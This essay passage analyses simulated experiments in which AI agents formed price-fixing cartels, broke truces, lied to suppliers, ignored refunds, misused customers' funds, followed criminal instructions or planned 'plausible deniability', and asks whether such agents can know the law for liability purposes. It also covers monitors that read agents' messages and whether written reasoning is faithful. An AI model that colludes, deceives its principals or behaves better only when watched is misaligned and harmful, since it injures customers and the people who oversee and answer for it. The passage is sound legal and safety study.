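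In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail one another. Customers almost always buy the cheapest drink, so an agent that raises its price alone loses its sales. To charge more without losing them, it has to persuade the other agents to raise their prices too.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes some simulated runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 said an act was illegal and did it anyway. The simulation includes a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and in one run Opus 4.8 considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion. It reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message, agreed to fix prices, and raised those of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It soon noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened other agents with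 a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. Andon Labs also saw agents divide the market, which American courts generally treat as severely as price-fixing.

Opus 4.8 described its plan as "tacit price coordination". Tacit collusion involves no communication, but the agent was arranging the coordination by e-mail, so it misapplied a real legal concept in its own favour. A deployer who relies on an agent to judge what is lawful should expect mistakes like this.

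Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to join a cartel. In one case it said that colluding would be "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had refused, saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs interprets Opus 4.8's refusals as fear of consequences. If that is right, the agent would probably behave worse in a business where it saw no sign that anyone was checking.

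### Claude Fable 5 and "plausible deniability"

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) described five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

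The samples are small. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Even the headline scores on the main benchmark average only five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, but a single log of two agents agreeing on a price is enough to establish that models can form cartels without anyone telling them to.

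Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its e-mails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, when a price war was reducing its profits, it considered a pricing agreement with a competitor. It wrote that it was unsure whether explicit coordination would violate competition rules, and that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It then pursued the idea. In two other passages, it called a plan "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

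An executive who had written those notes would struggle to explain them to a jury, since people who think they are acting lawfully rarely plan how to deny it. The agent's notes are a little harder to interpret, because the later one expresses doubt about a rule that the earlier one stated flatly. Agents on this benchmark produce more text than a model can hold in its context at once, so software condenses the older material, which Andon Labs calls compaction. The earlier note may therefore no longer have been in the model's context when it wrote the later one. The log shows that Fable 5 could state the rule, but it is weaker evidence that the rule was still in its context when the agent proposed the deal.

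Some of what the agent did looks worse than it is. NeuronFeed, an AI news digest, describes a case in which Fable 5 openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Though possibly hypocritical, this is roughly what an antitrust lawyer would advise, because refusing the invitation avoids an agreement and matching a competitor's public price is legal.

Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from another distributor. But it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does great harm. Alternatively, developers may train their models more thoroughly to refuse obvious fraud than to avoid lying in e-mails about prices.

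None of this was particularly profitable. Fable 5 finished behind both of its competitors in the Arena, including GPT-5.5, which had stayed out of every cartel.

### Deals made and broken

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Andon Labs ran it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in a simulated vending competition. The agents e-mailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed dividing up the products or setting minimum prices anyway.

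The agents did not reliably keep these deals. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes the news site TechCrunch's account of one broken deal. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the agreement to fix prices is itself the violation, so a company that cheats on a cartel has still committed the offence. A prosecutor does not have to prove that anybody carried out the agreement. If the espresso shop's agent agreed to a $400 minimum in the morning and sold at $399 in the afternoon, the shop would still be exposed to legal action, even though it had lost most of the profit from the cartel.

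GPT-5.5 refused every invitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol issued invitations itself. The comparison is loose because the two competed against different models. Still, a deployer who has tested one version of a model should not assume that the next will behave the same way.

The agents in these runs could also e-mail management. Every e-mail received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. TechRepublic considers this a common failure in business, and warns that an agent with a hard profit target may learn that raising a complaint changes nothing. In a real company, the e-mails would also have legal weight. A human might first learn of a price agreement from the agent's e-mail, and an automatic reply would be weak evidence that anyone wanted to know about it.

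Opus 5 also ignored customers who were owed refunds. According to TechRepublic, it refunded only $8.54 over six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. During one run, Opus 5 wrote that ignoring refund requests carried no obvious penalty.

These findings seem at odds with Anthropic's own. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The results could both be correct, since a model competing for money over a year faces very different incentives from one in a standard audit.

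### Whether the agents were only playing

An agent that believes its business is simulated may have done nothing wrong, like a person who forms a cartel in a board game. Andon Labs accepts that the models often know they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 based its decision partly on what "this sim" permitted, and Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

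The objection is a good one against using these runs to predict how often an agent would break the law in a real shop, but it is less good as a reassurance. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as people can tell a video game from reality. A real business also reaches the agent as sales figures and e-mails, so an agent that tolerates cartels in simulations could mistake the espresso shop for a simulation and tolerate them there too.

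Andon Labs' instructions also invite aggressive business tactics. BusinessDay reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". According to Futurism, that model also formed a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told in its Arena instructions that the less profitable agents would be shut down, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page that quotes Anthropic's safety report. Many human employees would also cut corners under such orders.

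But the instructions cannot explain why some models formed cartels and GPT-5.5 did not, since all were competing for the same prize. Still, a manager who tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" can less credibly claim to be surprised when it breaks the law than one who asks for good profits. Lawbreaking under harsh instructions therefore reveals less about the agent and more about the manager.

### Messages, threats and prices in an auction

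In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of messages from the effect of pressure by varying them one at a time. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In every round, software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their two prices. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

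In the basic version, the sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each could send one message per round to all the others. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude. The researchers ran ten sessions with messaging and ten without.

They then tried two kinds of pressure. In a note, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any seller that failed to maintain healthy margins. For oversight, they warned sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences. If the monitor, also a language model, gave the messages its highest collusion score, the software cut all later messages to five characters.

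| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Messages and the executive's note | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Messages, oversight and the note | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

Messages raised the average trade price by less than $3, and the two intervals overlap. The executive's note had a much larger effect, and once sellers had received it, the threat of losing their licences made no visible difference. The note did not mention collusion, and a chief executive could send a similar one to a pricing agent without any thought of a cartel.

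The high prices after the note could have a cause other than collusion, though. A seller that expects management to judge it on its average trade price has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the other sellers do, since refusing a low-priced sale improves its average. The sellers also gained little from their high prices. Those with messages earned an average total of $451, compared with $613 for those without, although these intervals also overlap. The figures imply that the sellers with messages made only a little over half as many trades, because buyers would not meet their prices.

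Agrawal and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to read the sellers' reasoning and rate how much they were trying to coordinate. These ratings may be unreliable, but the trade prices do not depend on them. Reliability is a more serious concern for *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, because its main figures come from a model's scores. In that experiment, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message one another. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored the conduct for illegality out of ten. The share of games scoring seven or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4, both made by xAI.

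o3 was also one of the contestants, so it was marking its own work along with everybody else's. Its idea of illegality was also broad. In some games sellers could not write to one another, and o3 still gave nine out of ten to a seller that had arranged its price with a buyer. A buyer and a seller who settle on a price have normally just made a sale (though an exchange may forbid them to arrange it in advance). The percentages therefore say little about how often a court would find a violation. Many of the messages need no grader, however. Sellers proposed minimum prices to one another, asked for confirmation and warned against undercutting.

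Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the case of the espresso shops. Three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

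The first group had probably formed an illegal cartel, and the second had probably done nothing illegal. Anthropic uses the game to illustrate a wider tendency for similar agents to make similar choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their work the same name. Two shops that run the same model might therefore set the same price without either watching the other, which would be even harder to call an agreement.

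### A seashell broker with its customers' money

Agents acting alone have also broken the law in simulations. In one from 2023, researchers showed that OpenAI's GPT-4, working as a trading agent, could trade on inside information and then deceive the people it worked for. Manabat describes this research in *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 legal note.

That demonstration prompted a larger study at the Bank of Italy. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025), in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, asked whether a model in charge of a financial firm would take its customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The first version, from November 2024, covered nine models, and a later one covered twelve. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the results are better evidence of how such agents respond to incentives than of what current ones will do.

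The researchers based their story on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm. They changed every name and left out cryptocurrency so that a model would have to apply general principles rather than repeat what it had read about the scandal. Each model played Naga, the chief executive of a firm that buys and sells seashells for its customers. The firm had $300,000 in the bank and a debt to repay. The instructions stated that all the money and shells belonged to the customers and that Naga could use them only to carry out customers' orders.

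The models behaved very differently from one another in this basic version, which had no explicit constraints, and only a minority acted ethically. Biancotti and colleagues then changed Naga's tolerance for risk, the expected profit from misusing the money, the regulation of the industry and the firm's internal controls. They measured the effects with logistic regression, which estimates how much each change shifts the odds of an outcome.

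Most models responded to money and punishment much as economic theory predicts people will. They misused the funds more often when the expected gain was large, and less often when the instructions described a regulator with heavy penalties. Internal audits, however, made most models less careful. The researchers suggest that the models may have treated the audits as checks on profitability rather than legal compliance. If so, telling an agent about audits meant to prevent misconduct could make misconduct more likely.

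To check whether the models understood the duty they were breaching, the researchers also asked them directly what fiduciary duty means in finance. Every model answered correctly, including GPT-4o, which had taken the customers' money every time in the basic version. The duty here is the one a firm owes to customers whose property it holds, which is separate from the duty Delaware directors owe to their company. The researchers suspect that most of the models treated breaking the law as one more drawback to weigh against the likely gain. The espresso company's instruction to maximise long-run profit encourages the same reasoning.

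Fable 5 raised the legal problem while working and then justified going ahead anyway. GPT-4o could state the rule when asked, but seems not to have connected it with what it was doing. It would therefore have passed a test that checked only whether it knew the law.

A newer test, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models were not reliably safer, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024. The liability gap does not arise in this scenario, however, because the agents were helping a person who had already decided to commit a crime.

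### Being aware of the news and being aware of the law

American insider-trading law and Delaware's rule against knowing illegality both depend on what a person knew. But insider-trading liability depends mainly on whether the trader was aware of the inside information, while liability under Delaware's rule tends to depend on whether the fiduciary knew that the conduct was illegal.

The main prohibition on insider trading comes from Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The rule forbids fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. As Manabat points out, it contains no mention of insider trading. The SEC and the courts derived that ban from duties of trust. A company's insiders must disclose important inside information before trading its shares, or not trade. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court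 extended liability to outsiders who misuse information in breach of a duty to its source. O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm advising on a possible takeover, did not work on the deal but traded on what he had learned about it.

Courts long disagreed about whether insider trading required using the inside information or only having it. The SEC responded in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which treats a trade as based on inside information if the person making it "was aware of" the information at the time. The rule still covers a trader who would have bought the shares anyway, unless she committed to the trade before learning the information. This makes the rule easier to apply when a language model does the trading. If the information was in the text the model had just read, a court doesn't have to examine the model's internals to find out why it bought, but it must still decide whether a model can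 be aware of anything.

Besides awareness, liability under Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Most lower courts also accept a severe form of recklessness. Scienter concerns the deception, so a trader can have it without knowing which rule she is breaking.

Suppose a supplier tells the espresso company in confidence that a larger firm is about to buy the supplier. The espresso company's treasurer reads the message and buys the supplier's shares for the company, mistakenly believing that only the supplier's own employees can be guilty of insider trading. Because she knew the news was confidential and traded on it without telling the supplier, a civil court could find a violation, and her mistake about the law would be no defence. Under Delaware law, the same mistake might save her from a finding of bad faith,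 because she did not knowingly cause the company to break the law.

Criminal law is a little closer to Delaware's rule. Prosecutors must prove that the trader acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that she realised she was doing wrong, even if she could not have named the rule. Unusually, a person who proves that she did not know of an SEC rule cannot be imprisoned under the Securities Exchange Act for violating it, though she can still be fined. An agent's note that a trade would be illegal bears on questions like these, but in an ordinary civil case, a note showing that it had read the news would matter more.

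A stricter rule applies to tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, usually for more than the market price. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards an offer, Rule 14e-3 forbids anyone else who has important information about it from trading. The rule applies if the trader knows, or "has reason to know", that the information is not public and came from the bidder, the target or people working for them, even if the trader breached no duty. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in O'Hagan's case too. Because the rule covers traders who had "reason to know", a court can ask what a sensible person would have realised, and a trader who missed the obvious can still be liable.

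Now suppose the treasurer never reads the supplier's message. The company has given its spare cash to a trading agent that can also read company e-mail, and the supplier writes to the head of purchasing that the larger firm will announce a tender offer on Monday. On Friday the agent buys the shares. The head of purchasing knew about the offer but not the trade, while the treasurer knew the agent was trading but hadn't heard about the offer. Only the agent had both pieces of information, but the company was the legal buyer. Whether the company was aware of the offer therefore depends on whose awareness counts as the company's.

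Rule 10b5-1 gives a defence to companies in which one employee has inside information and another picks the trades. The company must show that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. In this example, no individual made the decision. A court could treat the treasurer as that individual because she set the agent to work, and the company might well succeed. The court could instead hold that the defence is unavailable when software chooses the trade. Manabat found no statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI systems, and no court appears to have decided the question.

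## Whether a machine can know or intend

A court would have to settle what awareness means for a program before it could decide whether the espresso company's trading agent was "aware" of the supplier's message. Anyone who argues that nobody is in breach has already assumed one answer, because the argument's second premise is that the agent itself knows nothing.

"Knowing" could mean at least three things. A program *holds the facts* if it contains information about its situation that affects what it does. For example, a pricing program holds yesterday's prices if different prices would have led it to charge something else today. A program *represents the law* if something in it, such as a sentence in its notes, stands for the claim that the act is illegal. A program is *consciously aware* if it has experiences, as a manager does when she reads an alarming e-mail.

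The claim that a machine cannot know or intend is easiest to defend if knowing means conscious awareness, which nobody has shown any current agent to have, and hardest if knowing means holding the facts, since even a table of profit estimates does that. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to aim for. On those definitions many AI systems plausibly have both, and experiments can largely settle whether a particular system does. Critics object that people only talk *as if* a program had beliefs because doing so helps them predict what a mechanism will do. How much that objection matters in court depends on what the legal tests require.

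### What a court has to find

Courts judge intent without inspecting a defendant's consciousness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, who told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and would have to judge his intent from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

What jurors must find depends on the rule. Delaware's rule leans towards requiring an understanding of the law, whereas criminal law is mostly concerned with whether the defendant knew the facts. In *Taaffe* (1984), for example, a man brought cannabis into Britain believing that it was currency and, wrongly, that importing currency was illegal. He was not guilty because he would have committed no offence on the facts as he believed them, and his mistake about the law made no difference.

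Neither kind of rule requires separate proof of consciousness. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, take the common view that AI systems lack the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability rests. That view fairly explains why people think punishment can be deserved, but courts could always assume consciousness because every defendant was a human being or an organisation of human beings. With a program, a court would have to require consciousness to be proved or rely on the same outward evidence that it uses for people. Companies are an imperfect precedent for relying on outward evidence. They have no minds and can still commit crimes, but Ashton acknowledges the reply that this works only because companies consist of people who act with intent.

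### A definition that needs no mind

Computer scientists have tried to define intention so that a program can be tested for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in terms of an agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been guaranteed. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to burn anyway.

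The full definition also covers agents that have several reasons or face uncertainty. It compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side of the inequality is the total payoff U that the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the payoff it would expect from the alternative if, in certain circumstances W, a set of outcomes Y stayed as the actual policy would have made them. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in the present circumstances if the outcome belongs to Y, the circumstances belong to W, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. This last condition keeps side effects like Alice's car out of Y.

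Suppose an agent holds its price at $385 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used, and values tomorrow's profit at 95 per cent of today's. Cutting its price to $332 would earn it more today, but its rival would respond by charging the competitive price of $295 for one day. The agent would match that price, and then both would return to $385.

| The agent's choice | Profit today | Tomorrow's profit, discounted | Total |
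|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at $385 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Cut to $332, and the rival retaliates | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Cut to $332, with the rival guaranteed to charge $385 tomorrow | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Holding its price is better for the agent than cutting it only because of how the rival will respond tomorrow, so the agent holds its price intending to keep the rival's price high. The high price also leaves some customers without a machine, but the agent does not intend that. It would hold its price even if those customers were going to go without anyway, because a price cut would then win fewer sales.

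Nothing in this example is illegal, since the two agents only watch each other's prices. If the agent sends the message proposing a $400 minimum, however, it does so to obtain the competitor's commitment, which is what the Sherman Act forbids. It would gain nothing from the proposal if the competitor were already committed to $400. By contrast, an agent that would have sent the message even if it gained nothing from the commitment, perhaps because it sends every competitor the same routine text, did not intend to form a cartel.

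Even the agent that wants the commitment does not intend to break the law as such, because illegality itself adds no profit. Silence would be no more profitable if it were illegal too. Covering the illegality requires the wider notion that English lawyers call oblique intent. For example, a man who puts an unreliable bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent is almost certain that it will follow from the action or from the success of the plan. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that under narrower definitions, unacceptable outcomes can be passed off as unintended side effects. A cartel's illegality could count as obliquely intended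 only if the agent was almost certain of it, so the agent would have to represent the law.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is broader than the one Ward and colleagues use. The agent must have been free to act otherwise, able to observe the result, and able to foresee that its action could cause that result. It must also have had an aim, but an "implicit aim" is enough, and the agent has one whenever it passed over an action that was less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that this describes how courts infer purpose from conduct. But the definition seems too broad, because it implies that the espresso agent aims to leave customers without machines just because a lower price was available.

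These definitions depend on what the agent expects, which is hard to find in a program that learned by trial and error. Such programs plan implicitly, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out, so their intentions are not written down anywhere inside them. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based on behaviour, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed in advance. They apply it to a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places went to the coin wherever it was, so it did intend to get it.

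A tester can't add the fact that a rival's price is guaranteed to a finished Q-learning table, so the tester would have to retrain the program in a market where the rival never reacts. Calvano and colleagues came close to this test by removing the programs' memory of past prices, and the extra profit nearly vanished. This is some evidence that the programs charged high prices to influence each other, though the later doubts about whether their reactions deter price cuts apply here too.

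Language models raise a different problem, because telling a model that an outcome is already settled may also affect its behaviour in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or may have shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A tester who told the espresso agent that the competitor had already agreed to $400 would face the same difficulty. If the agent then stopped sending messages, the reason might be that its goal had already been met, or that the word "agreed" had led it to consider antitrust law.

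### Intention without personhood

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat an agent's conduct as intentional without making the agent a legal person. They see legal intent as a tool for deciding when legal consequences follow, and say it has never been a description of anyone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Gervais and Nay also think it doesn't matter that a program's goals come from its designers, since the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds.

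They would have courts weigh five factors, which can be tried on the agent that fixes the $400 minimum.

| Factor | What a court would look for | The espresso agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The agent chose methods that nobody had given it | Strong, since nobody proposed a cartel |
| Goal persistence | It kept its goal and changed its methods when it met obstacles | Strong if it had tried other ways to raise profit |
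| Inducement of reliance | Its design led people to trust it | Weak, since customers saw only a price |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Mixed, since the messages are clear but the model's workings are not |
| Deployment context | High stakes or vulnerable people, as in finance or health care | Weak |

Gervais and Nay support the factors on autonomy and persistence with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while files, permissions and settings kept failing. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached a deal, and they regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. An AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human steering,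 so the figures deserve some caution. The results are decent evidence of purposeful behaviour, but neither experiment tested whether an agent recognised a legal limit.

The factors also mix intent with responsibility. Opacity and deployment context may be good reasons to hold somebody responsible, but they aren't evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they treat intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. Delaware's rule, however, requires that someone knowingly broke the law, which such a finding of intent would not show. Gervais and Nay also accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a suit for damages but not in a criminal trial. They would leave criminal guilt with humans, because punishment presupposes someone others can meaningfully blame and sanction.

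O'Keefe et al. (2025), who want the law to impose duties on agents directly, reject the claim that AI systems cannot have mental states, and add that courts could look for functional equivalents instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's goal as a proxy for a guilty mind. A goal of promoting copyright infringement would point to intent, while a broad goal such as maximising engagement at all costs might point only to recklessness or negligence. The instruction to maximise long-run profit is about as broad as a goal can be, so this proxy would probably not establish knowledge in the espresso case either.

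### Whose intentions they are

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take the opposing view that agents have no intentions in the human sense. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers an explanation of why agents nevertheless seem to have them. Before any machine-learning system begins to learn, a person chooses its objective function, the formula that defines success. The developer then selects training data and corrects the system's behaviour, a deployer picks the task and the safeguards, and a user writes instructions. Hilbert concludes that the output is a composite of these people's intentions. This would cease to be true only if a system could replace its objective with one independent of human input, which no existing system can do.

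Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses the die's shape, though not which side comes up, and so bears some responsibility for the results that shape makes likely. The degree of responsibility depends on how specific the maker's intention was and on what the maker knew or should have known.

This is a persuasive guide to whom to hold responsible, but it does not show that the agent has no intentions. A salesman whose employer sets his sales target can still form his own plan to bribe a customer. Tracing the human intentions also does not close the liability gap under a rule that requires knowledge. The people who told the espresso agent to make money intended it to do so, but if they were at most reckless about a cartel, none of them knowingly caused one.

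A more serious objection is that an agent's beliefs may be too unstable to count as beliefs. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily modifies what a language model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In a vending-machine run, Claude Fable 5 stated flatly at one point that price fixing is illegal and doubted it at another, whereas a human manager who knows this one day normally still knows it the next. A court could reply that it needs only the agent's state at the moment of the act. But it could then make much less use of what the agent wrote at other times, and such writing is often the best evidence against a human defendant.

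Denying that machines can know anything also has a drawback, since it can leave no one liable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) takes the traditional position that an AI agent cannot be responsible for a crime because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity and knowledge. It finds no party liable in nine of the 20 scenarios it analyses.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

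A language-model agent's written reasoning seems to offer the look inside the head that the judge in *Moloney* thought impossible. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to check. Researchers can ask the model for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

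In the clearest failures, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and the model changes its answer to match, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. An agent could write that it raised a price because costs had gone up when the real cause was a message from a competitor.

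Models vary widely in how faithfully their stated reasoning reflects how they reached their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Other researchers found that training a model only on whether its final answers were correct lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Training a pricing agent only on profit might have a similar effect, but these studies did not test that.

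*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. A remark about antitrust law at the end of a long deliberation may therefore have come too late to affect the decision. Notes can still affect conduct, however. When Fish and colleagues put warnings about price wars into pricing agents' plans, the price of an espresso machine rose by about $8.

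All this weakens an agent's notes as evidence of why it acted more than as evidence of what it knew. A manager who fixes prices for the money may know that it is illegal, even if that knowledge does not influence her decision. Similarly, the sentence "this is illegal" can show that an agent represented the law, even if the sentence did not drive its choice. Once written, the sentence also becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next words, so the information is available when the agent acts.

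The sentence might still not show knowledge, because training text contains many accounts of cartels and a model might write "illegal" only because the word usually appears in them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test that could help. Researchers change a factor that the reasoning treats as decisive and check whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. A tester could rerun the espresso agent's decision with a statement that the law now lets small shops agree on prices. If the agent had been planning to keep the deal deniable and now proposed it openly, its earlier secrecy must have depended on the law. If nothing changed, the word "illegal" would be much weaker evidence of knowledge. The published accounts of the vending-machine cartels do not describe a test like this.

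### Three agents compared

| Agent | Holds the facts | Represents the law | Consciously aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | Yes: recent prices and what each response has earned | No | Nothing suggests it |
| Language-model agent that only sets prices | Yes | It can usually state the rule if asked, but no study reports it doing so while pricing | Not established |
| Agent that writes "this is illegal" and goes ahead | Yes | Yes, unless a test shows that the words are empty | Not established |

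The Q-learning program knows nothing in the sense that matters most to Delaware's rule, but the agent that writes "this is illegal" probably does know something in that sense. Requiring conscious awareness would preserve the premise that the agent knows nothing, but courts have never had to apply that requirement.

The language-model agent that only sets prices is the hardest of these cases. People know many things they are not thinking about, and a manager who had taken an antitrust course would struggle to convince a jury that she did not know the rule. The jury would assume that she had connected the rule to her own conduct, because nearly anyone would. That assumption is much less reliable for a language model. In the seashell-broker experiment, for instance, GPT-4o could explain fiduciary duty but breached it.

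### Compliance by ignorance

Suppose Delaware applied its rule for fiduciaries to the agent itself, forbidding it to knowingly cause the company to break the law. Three versions of the espresso agent each fix the $400 minimum with the competitor. The first is a learning program whose builders gave it a button for offering a minimum price, and it has learned that pressing the button increases profit. The second is a language model whose developer removed everything about antitrust from its training text. The third is an ordinary language model that writes "this is illegal" and goes ahead. All three cause the same violation and overcharge customers by the same amount, but only the third breaches the rule, because the other two have no internal representation of the law.

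A developer could therefore make an agent compliant by training it to refuse illegal deals, or by ensuring that it never learned which deals were illegal. Keeping it ignorant would let the company keep its profit from the cartel. A sensible safeguard, such as having the agent check the law before every deal, could give it the knowledge that puts it in breach.

People have a similar incentive to stay ignorant, but the law limits how much ignorance helps them. In some circumstances courts treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists normally counts as knowing it. But a program that has never represented antitrust law can't be wilfully blind to it, because it has no suspicion that it could avoid confirming. Any wilful blindness would be that of the people who kept the law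 out of the program.

Requiring only that the agent have the facts would solve the problem. Ashton does this by applying to programs the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. But this approach would treat an agent that ignored a clear prohibition the same as one that misjudged an unclear rule. In the TransUnion case, that difference separated bad faith from imperfect compliance.

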